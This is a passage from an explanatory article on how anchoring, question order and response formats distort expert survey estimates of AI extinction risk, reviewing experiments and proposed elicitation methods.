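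The control group's average estimate was 219. Every group with an ID number gave significantly higher estimates, and none of the warned groups differed significantly from the unwarned group with an ID number. The warnings did have some effect, but students corrected for whatever bias the warning described, even when the description was wrong. Those who read beforehand that large numbers raise estimates averaged about 500, while those who read, wrongly, that large numbers lower estimates averaged 641. One group got the warning only after answering and reduced its average from 745, but not by enough to remove the effect.

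In a survey about extinction, nobody knows whether a plain percentage question makes answers too high or too low. Warning respondents about a bias in either direction would probably push their answers the other way, even if the warning was wrong. Respondents also can't be relied on to report whether the question affected them. The students who said the ID number hadn't affected them still averaged 365.

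Warnings may work better against starting points that people come up with themselves. In Epley and Gilovich's *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), a warning led people to adjust further from their own starting values but not from numbers the researchers supplied. A warning might therefore help respondents who start from 50% without being prompted, though the experiment had only 48 participants.

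A prize for accuracy did no better. Wilson and colleagues offered 58 students dinner for two for the most accurate answer. For some, the prize was for the question about doctors, and for others it was for one about varieties of rice. The ID number raised estimates of the number of doctors about as much in both groups. Students competing on the question about doctors wrongly thought the number had affected them less than it affected other people. Rewards can help when people are able to work out the right answer, as with bets on several draws from a bag. People cannot calculate the probability of extinction this way, and no one could ever collect a prize for estimating it accurately.

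### Reasons why the number is wrong

If an anchor works by bringing supporting evidence to mind, asking for evidence against it should weaken its effect. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought in a dented ten-year-old Opel and told some of them he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and others 5,000. He asked whether that was too high or too low, and then what the car was worth. With half of the experts, he first mentioned a friend who disagreed with the price and asked for arguments against it.

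| | Average after 2,800 marks | Average after 5,000 marks | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons requested | 2,520 | 3,563 | 0.47 |
| Reasons against the price | 2,783 | 3,130 | 0.16 |

Thinking of reasons reduced the effect by about two-thirds. The size of the reduction is uncertain because each group had only 15 experts, but this is one of the few remedies that have worked on experienced people judging something in front of them. The experts may also have felt freer to contradict a customer after the friend had done so. But politeness can't easily explain why the experts who heard the low price raised their estimates, since a higher valuation was unlikely to offend the car's owner.

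A second experiment shows why the method is risky in surveys that ask for probabilities. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked 31 students for the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be a candidate in it. The anchors were 20% and 80%, which the students believed a random device had generated. Some students listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and others listed none.

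The reasons affected the estimates regardless of the anchor. Students who argued for the event gave estimates almost one standard deviation higher than those who argued against it, while the two anchors produced a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. The anchors affected estimates in every group, and the study was too small to show whether giving reasons weakened that effect.

Asking respondents why AI might not cause extinction would therefore lower their answers even if the form contained no anchor. Asking for reasons on both sides would avoid favoring one side, but it would also give respondents new considerations to base their answers on. Asking for opposing reasons makes most sense when the designers know which number is biasing the answers, as they do with a printed example.

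### Training and expert protocols

Training in probability has worked better, though for a different purpose. *Developing expert political judgment* describes a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments in which less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy scores by 6 to 11%. The training included asking how often similar events had happened before and averaging several estimates. The scores don't show whether trained forecasters resisted anchors, and people estimating the chance of extinction have no list of similar past events to consult. Training might still help respondents distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%.

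Two well-known formal protocols for questioning experts, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) and SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), ask for lower and upper bounds before a best guess. This addresses Yudkowsky's objection to asking for the best guess first. An expert who has seriously considered how low and how high the figure could be should be less inclined to settle on the first number that comes to mind. In IDEA, experts answer privately, see one another's anonymous estimates, discuss the differences and then revise their own answers privately. In SHELF, a facilitator helps the group agree on one probability distribution.

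Asking for the bounds before the best guess seems to help less than its supporters hoped. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* compared people who gave their best guess before the bounds with people who gave it afterwards. Accuracy did not differ significantly in eight of nine tests, and neither order produced better-calibrated ranges. This is evidence against one step of the protocols, but it leaves open whether discussion and revision help.

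Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) review ways to estimate extinction risk and similar dangers in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They recommend that researchers use structured methods more often, particularly the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their answers over several anonymous rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI.

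Other people's estimates can also act as anchors. A private first round, like the one that began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, at least records what each expert thought before seeing them. Discussion can reveal an anchor without removing it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger described exchanges in which an expert relied on Toby Ord's estimate, a superforecaster objected that it was just one philosopher's opinion, and neither made any progress.

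### Changing the form

Researchers usually address order effects by shuffling the questions. This lets them measure the effect by comparing answers across orders, and it stops a fixed order from always favouring the same risk, but it doesn't remove the effect from individual answers. Suppose people give extinction an average of 3% if they have just answered a question about AI's benefits, and 6% if they get the extinction question first. If half the sample gets each order, the overall average is 4.5%, which is just the average for an equal mix of two questionnaires.

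*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that asking for the probability of an event by a fixed year gave different results from asking for the year by which it would reach a fixed probability. This happened for every prediction question in the 2016 survey, and in the pilot studies too. Averaging the answers to the two forms removes the error only if one form's answers are too early by as much as the other's are too late.

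Free numerical entry, which ESPAI already uses for the extinction question, removes the influence of ranges and the distortion from midpoints, but it also gives respondents less help. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* describes cancer specialists in the Netherlands who marked their probability estimates on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt uncomfortable because the line gave them so little guidance, and they tended to space their marks attractively. Asking them to picture a hundred patients with a particular combination of symptoms didn't work well either, because the disease was too rare.

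A list of reference events could supply that help. Spreading the events evenly should stop the list from favouring low or high answers, but they can be evenly spaced in at least two ways, by percentage points or by powers of ten. Events at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% are evenly spaced in percentage points but include nothing rare. With powers of ten, the middle of the list depends on where the list ends. It is 1 in 10,000 if the list runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, and 1 in 100,000 if the list continues to 1 in a billion. Respondents who choose by position would change their answers accordingly, and those who pick the lowest number, as several did with Karger's second list, would give answers 100 times lower.

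Researchers could ask whether extinction is more or less likely than each of several other events, instead of asking for a number. A person who put it above death by lightning and below death in a car accident would have given a range. If researchers then asked for an exact probability, they would be repeating the procedure psychologists use to produce anchoring in the laboratory.

Another option is to ask for the same probability twice, as a percentage and as "1 in X", and show respondents any conflict. If someone entered 5% and later 1 in 15 million, the form could display the answers as 750,000 in 15 million and 1 in 15 million, and let the person change either. Using the same denominator matters, since *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes take 1 in 700 to be a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It recommends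 giving a statistic in several formats to limit such misunderstandings.

Stan Pinsent suggested a similar check in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's research plans. For example, a person who put the chance of extinction at 1% from biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics would learn that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could then revise their answers.

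These checks would catch slips and show which number people prefer once they see both. They could also create an order effect, because respondents may keep their first answer and change the second just to be consistent. To test for this, researchers would have to randomly assign respondents to give either the percentage or the 1 in X figure first. If the two groups' final answers were similar, the format would have lost most of its influence. If one group ended up near 5% and the other near 1 in a million, each person's answers would be consistent, but the survey's results would still depend on which format came first.

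### Judging formats without a known answer

Researchers can test most forecasting formats by checking which one makes people more accurate, but this would not work for extinction even if they waited until 2100. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if humanity died out, and survival would fit forecasts of 5% and 1 in 15 million almost equally well, since the first gives survival a 95% chance and the second nearly 100%. An observer who had considered the two forecasts equally credible would then favour the lower one by only about 51 to 49.

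Calculating the risk by another method does not give a dependable standard either. Beard and colleagues examined 67 published estimates of existential hazards. In one case, two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

Rare events that do resolve are a partial substitute, but they require a very large number of forecasts. If each event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 independent events will happen, in which case the forecaster who gave the lowest probabilities gets the best score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers between 2,000 and 20,000 forecasts at a time and finds that one forecaster is more likely to be distinguishable from another as the number grows. The scoring rule also matters, because when a rare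 event happens, squared error barely distinguishes a forecast of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million, while a logarithmic score penalises the lower forecast twice as heavily.

Researchers can test a question format without waiting for outcomes by asking about risks whose frequency they already know, such as Karger's examples of deaths from lightning and falling fridges. But if every event on the test is extremely rare, any format that lowers all answers will appear to improve accuracy. The test should include both rare and fairly common events, so that a format scores worse if it leads people to answer 0.01% when the true figure is 10%. Someone who accurately estimates the risk of death from lightning might still be wrong about AI.

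Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. A participant might predict the median probability that a group of AI experts will give for extinction by 2100, and researchers could score that prediction within weeks. This rewards people for understanding views they don't share. It is much less useful for choosing a response format, because if asking for percentages inflates everyone's answers, the person who predicts the inflated median will score best.

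### Formats for ordinary forecasts and the institute's plans

Another possible test is whether a format gives stable results. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In the probability format, people divided 100% among five ranges. In the quantile format, the form listed probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, and for each one people filled in a value that they thought the outcome had that chance of falling at or below. Participants used both formats at different times.

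| | Probability format | Quantile format |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy that the three surveys in between could explain | 17% | 66% |

The quantile format was clearly better at identifying people who were consistently accurate. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, because the two formats needed different rules. In simulations, scores for the probability format bunched together when the outcome was unsurprising. The quantile format also confused some people, who, for example, gave a lower value for the 75% quantile than for the 50% quantile.

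These results apply most directly to questions about dates, because a yes-or-no question, such as whether extinction happens by 2100, has no quantiles to ask for. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form is a quantile format, and responses to it put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away instead of 34. The study by Zhu and colleagues gives some reason to expect that form to distinguish better between skilled and unskilled forecasters, but no reason to think that 17 years is closer to the truth.

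In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) planned to test formats for very small probabilities. They wanted to check whether top forecasters could judge such probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they were accurate in simulated worlds, where researchers would know the right answers. They also mentioned asking whether a risk was higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. Pinsent proposed that respondents first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

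In another comment on the plans, Vasco Grilo noted that the tournament asked about catastrophes that would kill 10% of humanity and about extinction, but nothing in between. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, a loss of about 99.99994%. Grilo suspected that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, and suggested asking about several intermediate levels. These would clarify the question, but they would also be new response options that would themselves influence the answers.

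Pavel Atanasov's experiment had produced only preliminary findings by September 2024, and no later ones seem to be public as of December 2026. A LEAP report co-author said in late 2025 that the panel included tests of framing and of how it collects answers, and promised to share more about them, but the institute doesn't appear to have published those results either.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and presents LEAP's repeated questioning of the same people as a partial solution. Repetition makes it easier to see who has changed their mind, but it doesn't remove a bias that is the same in every wave. If a form doubles everyone's answers each time, a rise from 2% to 4% still correctly shows that the panel thinks the risk has doubled, but both figures are twice what they should be.
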